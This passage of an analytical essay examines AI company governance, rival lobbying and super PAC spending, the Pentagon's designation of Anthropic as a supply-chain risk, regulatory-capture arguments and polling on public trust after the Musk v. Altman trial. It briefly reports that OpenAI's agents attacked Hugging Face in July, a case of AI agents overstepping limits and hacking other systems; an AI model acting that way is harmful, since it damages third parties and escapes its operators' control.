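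The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace the directors who could, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They are one step further from the decision than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, and they might meet the same resistance from staff and investors. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

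OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees because it elects the whole board. But its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so halting a profitable model would shrink the money it has for charity. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. However, Anthropic holds no charitable assets for a state to supervise, so if its trustees were too timid, the public could not complain to an official with a role like Bonta's. In February 2026, when the Trust already existed, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train stronger models without adequate safeguards. This is no evidence that the trustees can restrain the company, and only weak evidence that they cannot, because they may have agreed with the change.

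xAI started out with a public purpose and gave it up. Musk set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which had to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. It ended that status on 9 May 2024, when Musk's first suit against OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose was still pending. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. The change attracted so little notice that Musk's own lawyers still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

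Nobody had given xAI charitable donations, so Musk was free to do this, and it does not weaken the claim that OpenAI misused his donations. But it makes it harder to believe that he would have kept an AI company to a public mission.

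## How the rivals seek to influence government

Attorneys general supervise OpenAI as a charity, but governments also write safety rules for the whole industry, buy AI and decide which large building projects get official support. The founders who fell out now compete to influence those decisions. Most of this is ordinary politics, but if the press reports are right, a few episodes come closer to one competitor using the state against another.

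### Lobbying, public power and capture

Ordinary lobbying means trying to persuade officials and legislators. Companies also pay for advertisements that help friendly candidates, for the same purpose, but US law regulates this separately. The law protects lobbying even when a company hopes to hurt a competitor, and much of the evidence of lobbying is public, such as donation records and draft bills. A typical sign of ordinary lobbying is that the company asks for a general rule that would bind it as well as its rivals.

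A company uses public power against a competitor when it gets an official to act against that competitor or withhold something from it. A benefit to the company does not prove this, because any decision against one supplier helps the others. A message or witness showing that the company asked for the action would be convincing evidence. Signs that the official reason was a pretext would also help, such as officials skipping a required step or treating another firm more leniently for the same conduct. The request is more serious if the person making it also holds a government post, because that person owes a duty to the public.

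Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, and it is a lasting condition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss. It requires anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry worked for the change effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. For example, an inspector who passes one dirty kitchen after lunch with its owner may be corrupt or careless, but capture would mean that the inspectorate had passed dirty kitchens for years under rules the restaurants had helped to write.

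### Musk and the Stargate projects

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, an office Trump created to cut federal spending, while still running his companies. He served as a special government employee, a temporary position limited to 130 days of work a year. The White House said he would step aside if a conflict of interest arose.

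The day after Trump's inauguration, Altman appeared with him at the White House to announce Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture. The announcement surprised Musk, who was in the White House complex at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Tiger Brokers' *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*. He complained to aides and on X that the backers did not have the money. Public criticism of a rival's finances is ordinary competition, even from an official. The complaints to aides are closer to improper influence, but Stargate went ahead and there is no report that anyone acted on them.

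A more serious episode came in May 2025, when OpenAI and several partners, including the Emirati firm G42, were about to announce a large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2025), Musk intervened to get xAI into the deal and argued that Trump would not approve it. The announcement slipped by several days while the White House and others dealt with his objections. The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* links the dispute to his sudden appearance at Trump's meeting with Saudi officials during the same tour. The White House press secretary praised the agreement and did not mention Musk's objections.

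If this account is accurate, Musk tried to use public power against a competitor, relying on his closeness to the president to hold up its contract. The account rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI kept the deal. The Emiratis had business reasons to listen to Musk whatever Trump thought. MGX, a fund chaired by the same sheikh as G42, had invested heavily in xAI's $6 billion fundraising the previous December, although it also backed the American Stargate. Records of what Musk told G42 and testimony from the aides who handled his complaint would show whether he was claiming to speak for Trump or only predicting what Trump would do.

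Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed evidence on this subject in Musk v. Altman, but she did not find in that order that Musk had used political power against competitors. She also warned the lawyers that too many questions about it could unfairly prejudice the jury.

After leaving the government at the end of May 2025, Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Neither report says he was trying to influence AI rules.

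### Opposed money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought mainly over AI. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light rules and a single national framework that would override state laws. Public First, which started months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one committee for Republican candidates and another for Democrats. According to Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, each also has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

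The dispute follows the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports state laws such as those in New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Molly White, who runs the tracker, said the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Both companies say they are independent of the groups.

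Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses Federal Election Commission filings, shows that it had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. Of that, $50 million came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, and $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The total had grown by less than half a million dollars by 14 October. The group had announced commitments of $140 million, but the Brockmans backed out of a second $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI says the couple gave in a personal capacity.

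The Brockmans also supported Trump directly. Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, according to filings cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

Anthropic's share of Public First's money is harder to determine. The company gave the nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal gifts. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. It had not mentioned this restriction when it announced the first gift. It confirmed the restriction in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. By then many newspapers had reported that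 Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer thinks the confusion helped Public First, because politicians believed it had far more to spend on their elections than it did.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it seems. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised a New Jersey congressman by name and asked voters to call him, which may not legally count as campaigning. Anthropic's gifts could also pay for public education, leaving other donors' money free for elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, which the super PAC could spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Millions more came from undisclosed donors, so outsiders cannot tell what share came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

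| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, not for elections; Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
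| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when Bloomberg counted | 10 of 17 |

These totals differ from other counts. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for both camps together, but that figure covers only House and Senate races, and the networks also spent on state races. Adding up the committees' filings can also count the same money twice, because $47 million of the $52.16 million that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out by 14 October went to other committees (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*).

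Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him alone, about two fifths of the $50.7 million they put into primaries. Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result led to the employee protests that caused Leading the Future to lose the Brockmans' second gift.

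After that, both networks mostly avoided close races, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending up to late October into contested general elections. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because most of its money in the autumn went to candidates in safe seats. Its biggest competitive race was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress.

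Winning candidates did not always agree with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards.

All of this is lobbying in the broad sense. The networks backed general policies, and no filing shows either of them asking an official to act against the other's company. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants to overturn the rules allowing unlimited election spending, sees something closer to capture. The Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups before the midterms. It treats that money, the industry's lobbying and its gifts to Trump's inauguration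 as parts of one effort that had already brought "returns" in policy. To meet Carpenter's test for capture, the Center would still have to show that the gifts changed an official decision.

The election results are weak evidence against the centre's view, because opponents of regulation can block a bill without a majority. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the elections that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If the group's spending works, a bill will never reach a vote, and outsiders will find it hard to tell why.

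### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first to put its models on classified networks, but it refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use". When Anthropic kept its limits, Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove it from the government's supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal order on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

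Anthropic's competitors gained immediately. According to press reports, xAI had agreed that week to put Grok on classified systems on the Pentagon's terms. Hours after Trump's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had reached its own agreement for classified work and that it respected the same two limits Anthropic had sought. The contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law, while Anthropic wanted promises that would hold even if the law permitted the use. This difference weakens the case that the Pentagon used a pretext to punish Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance.

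There is good evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Judge Rita Lin, who also dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit, wrote that the Pentagon's own records gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as the reason for designating it a supply chain risk. On 27 August she set aside one of the two designations, finding that it went beyond the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

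A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The two rulings are compatible because the statutes differ. The statute before Lin requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, but the judges considered it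 sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, an official could call any of these companies a risk and choose which to exclude.

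None of this shows that a competitor arranged the exclusion. Brockman's $25 million gift to Trump's super PAC months earlier is the most obvious possible link, but no published message or witness connects it with the Pentagon's decision. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. On the present evidence, the government retaliated against Anthropic, and Anthropic's rivals took the work. If records showed that OpenAI or xAI had urged the designation, this would be a case of a company using public power against a competitor.

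### Officials who hold shares in AI companies

A financial stake in a decision can influence officials without any lobbying. A federal criminal statute forbids executive-branch employees from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. After full disclosure, the official who appointed them can waive the ban in writing by finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work.

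David Sacks, a venture capitalist and longtime business associate of Musk, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The White House gave him two ethics waivers that year, one for each field, noting that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that the claim of a conflict of interest was false, that he had followed the rules, and that the job had cost him money.

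Sacks had a conflict of interest as Thompson defines the term, and his need for a waiver confirms it. Its severity is harder to judge because his disclosures omit the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given holding was large enough to influence a man of his wealth. Broad support for the industry would also have helped hundreds of companies in which he had no stake. A stronger case against him would need a decision, made while he still held a stake in a company, that favoured that company over its competitors.

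Other officials had similar ties. Sriram Krishnan, who joined the White House as an adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders became Leading the Future's largest donors. Stigler's theory predicts such appointments, but governments also hire from industry because few other people know the technology. Past jobs are weaker evidence of industry influence than whether these officials ever decided against their former firms' interests.

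### Does asking for rules help a company against its rivals?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in 2023, when Altman suggested to senators that a new agency should license powerful models. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws. The accusation has four premises:

1. Safety rules cost money, and much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size.
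2. They would cost its rivals more than the company that asks for them.
3. The company would gain enough business from those rivals to outweigh its own costs.
4. This is why it supports the rules.

Anthropic's proposals support the first premise. The company wants developers to test models that pose catastrophic risks, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and run strong security programmes. It also wants governments to be able to fine companies and block dangerous models. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products.

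The second premise is usually an argument about start-ups. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.1 percent of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic would gain nothing by harming them. The exemption addresses the concern well for the smallest companies but does less for one that has just passed the threshold.

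The premise is more plausible for Anthropic's direct competitors. A company that already tests its models and limits risky releases would have to change little under a law requiring both, while a rival that does less would have to catch up. Anthropic released one powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders, and it would benefit if other companies had to be equally careful. But a power to block dangerous models would first affect whichever company had the most capable one, and that has often been Anthropic.

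For the third premise, the company comes out ahead only if the profit from customers it wins from rivals exceeds what the rules cost it. If the rules cost it $100 million a year and it wins a third of the customers its rivals lose, those rivals must lose customers worth more than $300 million a year in profit. Nobody has published estimates of these amounts for AI rules. Customers might not leave at all if the rules delayed every leading model by the same few weeks.

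The fourth premise is about motive, and the same conduct fits different motives. A sincere company would want its rivals bound by law, since its own caution achieves little if they race ahead, but a cynical company would want this too. Anthropic's support for tighter export controls on chips and for curbs on copying models through their outputs fits either motive, because Anthropic treats these as national security measures and they also hinder its Chinese competitors. Internal documents would be the best evidence. Without them, it would help to see whether Anthropic keeps supporting a rule that turns out to burden it more than OpenAI or Google.

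Critics can make a similar argument about opposition to regulation. A company that wants to release models quickly saves money if there are no rules, and Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans all have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Brockman answered that being "pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". These interests give legislators good reason not to rely on either camp's account of what a rule would do. A rule's value depends on its costs and the harm it would prevent, regardless of who supports it.

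### The accord of September 2026

The rivals also act together when their interests coincide. Google and Meta, which compete in AI models, fund the same super PAC, according to Michigan Public. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which brought xAI in) signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking into others, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

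Brockman signed for OpenAI while Leading the Future was spending his earlier gift on candidates who opposed restrictions. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation". Hunt replied that his group wanted "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman's signature and his gift are consistent if he prefers voluntary commitments and one federal law to a collection of state laws, though that preference would also suit OpenAI commercially.

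The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The accord could improve safety if the auditors are strict and publish their findings. It could also be a first step towards regulatory capture if the companies write the standards, choose and pay the auditors, and then cite the accord as a reason for Congress not to legislate. The first evidence of its effect will be who drafts the January standards and whether a company that fails an audit has to change anything.

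## What the disputes do to public trust

Outsiders cannot yet check whether the companies are keeping the promises they made in the September accord, so they have to decide how far to believe the people who signed it. Commentators thought the founders' quarrels had made that much harder. On 19 May 2026, the day after the verdict, Axios wrote that the trial had "cemented a growing public fear" that money, power and rivalry drive the people racing to control AI. Semafor's technology editor said that "everybody lost" because the embarrassing emails and diary entries would feed hostility to AI. Neither article cited a survey about the trial.

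### Trust and trustworthiness

Polls measure trust, which is the belief that someone will do what you rely on them to do, but not trustworthiness, which is whether they will. A customer may trust a mechanic who bills for repairs he never made, and avoid an honest one because his garage looks shabby.

A fall in trust is therefore not always harmful. A customer who finds out about the false bills and goes elsewhere has corrected a mistake. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that we should aim for well-placed trust, not simply more trust. Lower trust does harm when it rests on a false accusation, or when people hold one executive's conduct against companies he has nothing to do with.

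People can also trust someone to do one thing but not another. A subscriber might trust Altman to provide a working chatbot but not to tell his board everything it needs to know. Most poll questions are about AI in general, or about "businesses", so they can't separate these two kinds of trust.

### Attacks on X, in advertisements and in memos

Musk and Altman have insulted each other on X for years. In January 2026 Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, after another user linked it to several deaths. Altman replied that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Tesla's Autopilot.

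The July exchange followed Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on Friday 10 July. Clubic's *Scam Altman* (2026) dates the exchange to that weekend and describes both men as putting their own credibility at risk. Musk shared the news of the suit and accused Altman of stealing Apple's technology. He wrote "Scam Altman strikes again" and later that Altman "might literally love scamming more than any human alive!", according to International Business Times Australia. Altman replied that Musk was pitching stock-market investors on data centres in space as a short-term prospect. He also said he had tremendous respect for Apple.

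Musk treated a two-day-old allegation as fact. Investors could at least check Altman's reply, since SpaceX's prospectus describes its plans for computers in orbit, but Altman did not show that the plans were unrealistic.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also attacked each other. In February 2026, after OpenAI said it would test advertising in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot-like adviser interrupted its advice to promote a product. Altman wrote that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never insert advertisements that way. In March the press published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contract was "straight up lies". He apologised for the tone and said he had written it on a difficult day. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, reportedly accused Anthropic in a memo of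 overstating its revenue by billions of dollars by the way it counted sales made by its cloud partners.

The memos are better evidence than the commercials of what each company's leaders think of the other company, because the leaders wrote them for their own staff. They are still the opinions of competitors, and Amodei partly retracted his.

### What witnesses said about each man's honesty

After Musk testified, his lawyers used recorded depositions and a series of live witnesses to argue that Altman was untrustworthy, according to The Lowdown Blog's *In OpenAI-Musk Trial, Altman, Musk and AI Were All Tarnished* (2026). Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* reports that they cited eight witnesses who had questioned his honesty. Asked whether she thought Altman was honest by late 2023, Murati hesitated and said, "Not always." She added that he sometimes undermined her work and encouraged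 divisions among the executives. The jury also saw her 2022 memo about "constant panic" and "chaos and churn", though that was a complaint about management, not honesty. Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, described concerns about his truthfulness.

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Responding to the charge that he had stolen a charity, he said it was "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing" (Axios).

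Some of the eight witnesses relied on one another, so their accounts are not all independent. Sutskever, for example, learned much of what he knew from Murati. Both now run companies that compete with OpenAI, while Bret Taylor, who defended Altman's openness, chairs OpenAI's board. The testimony of Toner and McCauley deserves more weight, since they were among the people Altman had a duty to be candid with. Together, this evidence gives reasonable grounds to doubt that Altman was open with his directors in 2023, but it is much weaker support for the conclusion that OpenAI misleads its customers.

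Witnesses who had worked with Musk told jurors that he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, concerned Musk's honesty instead. Musk had described a simple betrayal, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reported that three days of questions had cast some doubt on his version. His 2017 emails about controlling a for-profit OpenAI were hard to reconcile with that version.

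Musk asked Savitt, "Can I answer this question without you interrupting me?" and Savitt said, "I don't know" (Bloomberg Law's *Ringside at Musk's Combative Week in Court* (2026)). The judge had ordered Musk to stay ready for recall, but he flew to China with Trump, and his lawyer apologised to the jury for his absence. Leaving was disrespectful to the court, but it is weak evidence of whether he had told the truth.

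The verdict was about timing, so the jury made no finding on anyone's honesty.

### Did people notice?

The disputes could have lowered trust in AI companies only if people noticed them and changed their minds because of them. Musk was already famous, but many Americans could not have lost trust in Altman because they did not know who he was. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from 21 to 23 April, just before jury selection. When asked how favorable their opinion was of several technology executives, 31 percent said they were not familiar with Altman, compared with 50 percent for Amodei and 2 percent for Musk.

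No large survey seems to have asked whether people followed the trial. The closest found that 47 percent of voters had very or somewhat closely followed "recent news stories about SpaceX and Elon Musk", which would include news of SpaceX's share sale (Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 15 to 16 June). Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026) asked about the trial, but only 137 people answered, so the margin of error is about eight points. The question described the trial and then asked for the respondent's "main concern" about it, with no option for having none. The most common answer, at 45 percent, was that companies put profits before safety.

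One survey, however, shows no sign that the trial drew many more people's attention to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans before and after the trial how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a lot" was 45 percent in February and March and 43 percent in June and July, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

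### Did they change their minds?

Unease about AI has grown, but most of the growth came before the lawsuits. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned:

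| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The jump came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and before Musk first sued. The figure then hardly changed through Altman's dismissal, both of Musk's suits and the trial, but concern has kept rising among adults under 30.

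Gallup and Bentley University measure trust in companies more directly than surveys of concern about AI do, by asking, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31 percent in 2025. Trust was lower still in 2023 and 2024, so it rose in 2025, the year after Musk sued OpenAI twice. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank, and the 3,270 interviews took place from 4 to 11 May, ending the day before Altman testified.

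Ratings of the leaders themselves are harder to compare. A poll of 1,566 registered voters, conducted by text message and landline, found far worse ratings than Verasight had found ten days earlier (Veleonis, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust*, 2026). In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the share who distrusted each leader, and TechSpot reports the share who trusted each one.

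| Leader | Verasight, April: favourable minus unfavourable | Veleonis, 2–4 May: positive minus negative | Generation Lab, August: trust him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | −10 | −51 | 31% |
| Musk | −13 | not given | 30% |
| Amodei | −1 | −33 | 24% |

Most of Altman's 41-point drop between the first two columns probably comes from differences in survey methods rather than the trial, since Amodei, who was not in the case, has a gap of 32 points. Verasight offered "not familiar" and "neither" as answers, and surveyed all adults, not just voters. The Veleonis interviews also ended before the former directors testified about Altman's honesty.

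Musk is the only leader about whom pollsters asked the same question before and after the trial. In Napolitan's polls of registered voters, 47 percent viewed him favourably in June 2025 and 42 percent in June 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the five-point drop is only just larger than chance would explain. His rating had been 44 percent in February 2025, and his activities other than the lawsuit could also have affected it over the following 16 months.

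The October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, also suggests stability. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In February, 63 percent had told Pew that it was advancing "too quickly" (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). Pew also let people say they were not sure, so the comparison is rough. AP-NORC's question about trust concerned the political parties, and about four in ten adults trusted neither of them on AI.

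### Were the disputes the cause?

Annenberg's survey is the closest thing to a test of the trial's effect on public opinion, because 1,241 of its respondents answered both before and after the trial. However, it had no questions about AI companies, their leaders or the trial. The share of the full sample that expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative was 41.9 percent in the spring and 39.5 percent in the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' areas rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent over the same four months, so the survey could detect a real change in opinion, though this one was on a subject unrelated to the founders.

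Annenberg's two surveys could also have missed a modest effect. If 30 percent of people followed the trial and their trust fell by an average of 10 points, while everyone else's stayed the same, trust across the whole population would fall by 3 points. That is within the surveys' margin of error for a change between them, which was nearly 5 points.

Public distrust may also have causes other than the disputes. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that people who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Party politics also matters. The Axios Harris ranking of company reputations put OpenAI's score 1 point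 higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Testimony that Altman was dishonest would not obviously affect one party more than the other, but his closeness to Trump might. Another possible cause is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. In August, according to Common Dreams, Amodei described AI's poor image as a crisis of trust with causes going back decades.

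No pollster appears to have asked the same question about OpenAI or xAI shortly before and shortly after the trial, so the claim that the disputes lowered trust in AI companies is untested. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans how trustworthy "the leaders of major AI companies" are, but it was conducted on 13 November, six months after the verdict, and asked about all the leaders together.

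To test the trial's effect on trust properly, a pollster would have had to interview the same people in April and June about OpenAI and about a company outside the case, such as Google. If trust in OpenAI had fallen from 30 to 22 percent and trust in Google from 40 to 36, then 4 points of OpenAI's 8-point drop would need an explanation specific to OpenAI. It is too late to do that for this trial. A pollster could still show a fair summary of the testimony to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers. This would show how the evidence affects people's views once they know it, but not how many had already come across it.

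Distrust of the industry was already widespread before anyone testified. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026) raised the concern in April that hostility to AI would bias the jury, and noted the arrest of a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), written for the research site Our World in Data, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, 52 percent of respondents were concerned rather than excited, and 9 percent were the reverse. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55 percent expected more harm than good, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

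Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because volunteers can distort the results badly. In one volunteer poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent in a random sample surveyed by Pew. YouGov's panels consist of volunteers, so its figures on AI companies call for caution, including the finding that about three in five Britons dislike the companies (Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). None of Roser's five surveys is about the companies' leaders.

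### Do quarrels between insiders inform the public?

Some people think the hostility is useful. A company will not volunteer evidence that its chief executive misled the board, but a rival has the motive and money to look for it, and a lawsuit lets him demand documents and question people under oath. Musk's suit brought out Brockman's journal and the list of Altman's investments. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted by Invezz, said that even in victory OpenAI had left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on the public record, and that institutional investors would use it to judge Altman's credibility. On this view, any loss of trust came from people knowing more. Field (2026) interpreted the trial this way in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*.

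Sworn testimony is better evidence than posts on X. Murati risked a perjury charge if she lied, and the other side could question her, whereas Musk risked very little by writing "Scam Altman".

Rivals in court choose what to reveal, and both sides quoted Musk's words from 2017 selectively. Each side can supply what the other leaves out, but that doesn't help when both would prefer silence or when a judge excludes a subject from the trial. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Judge Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. The jury also never learned that a prominent law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal.

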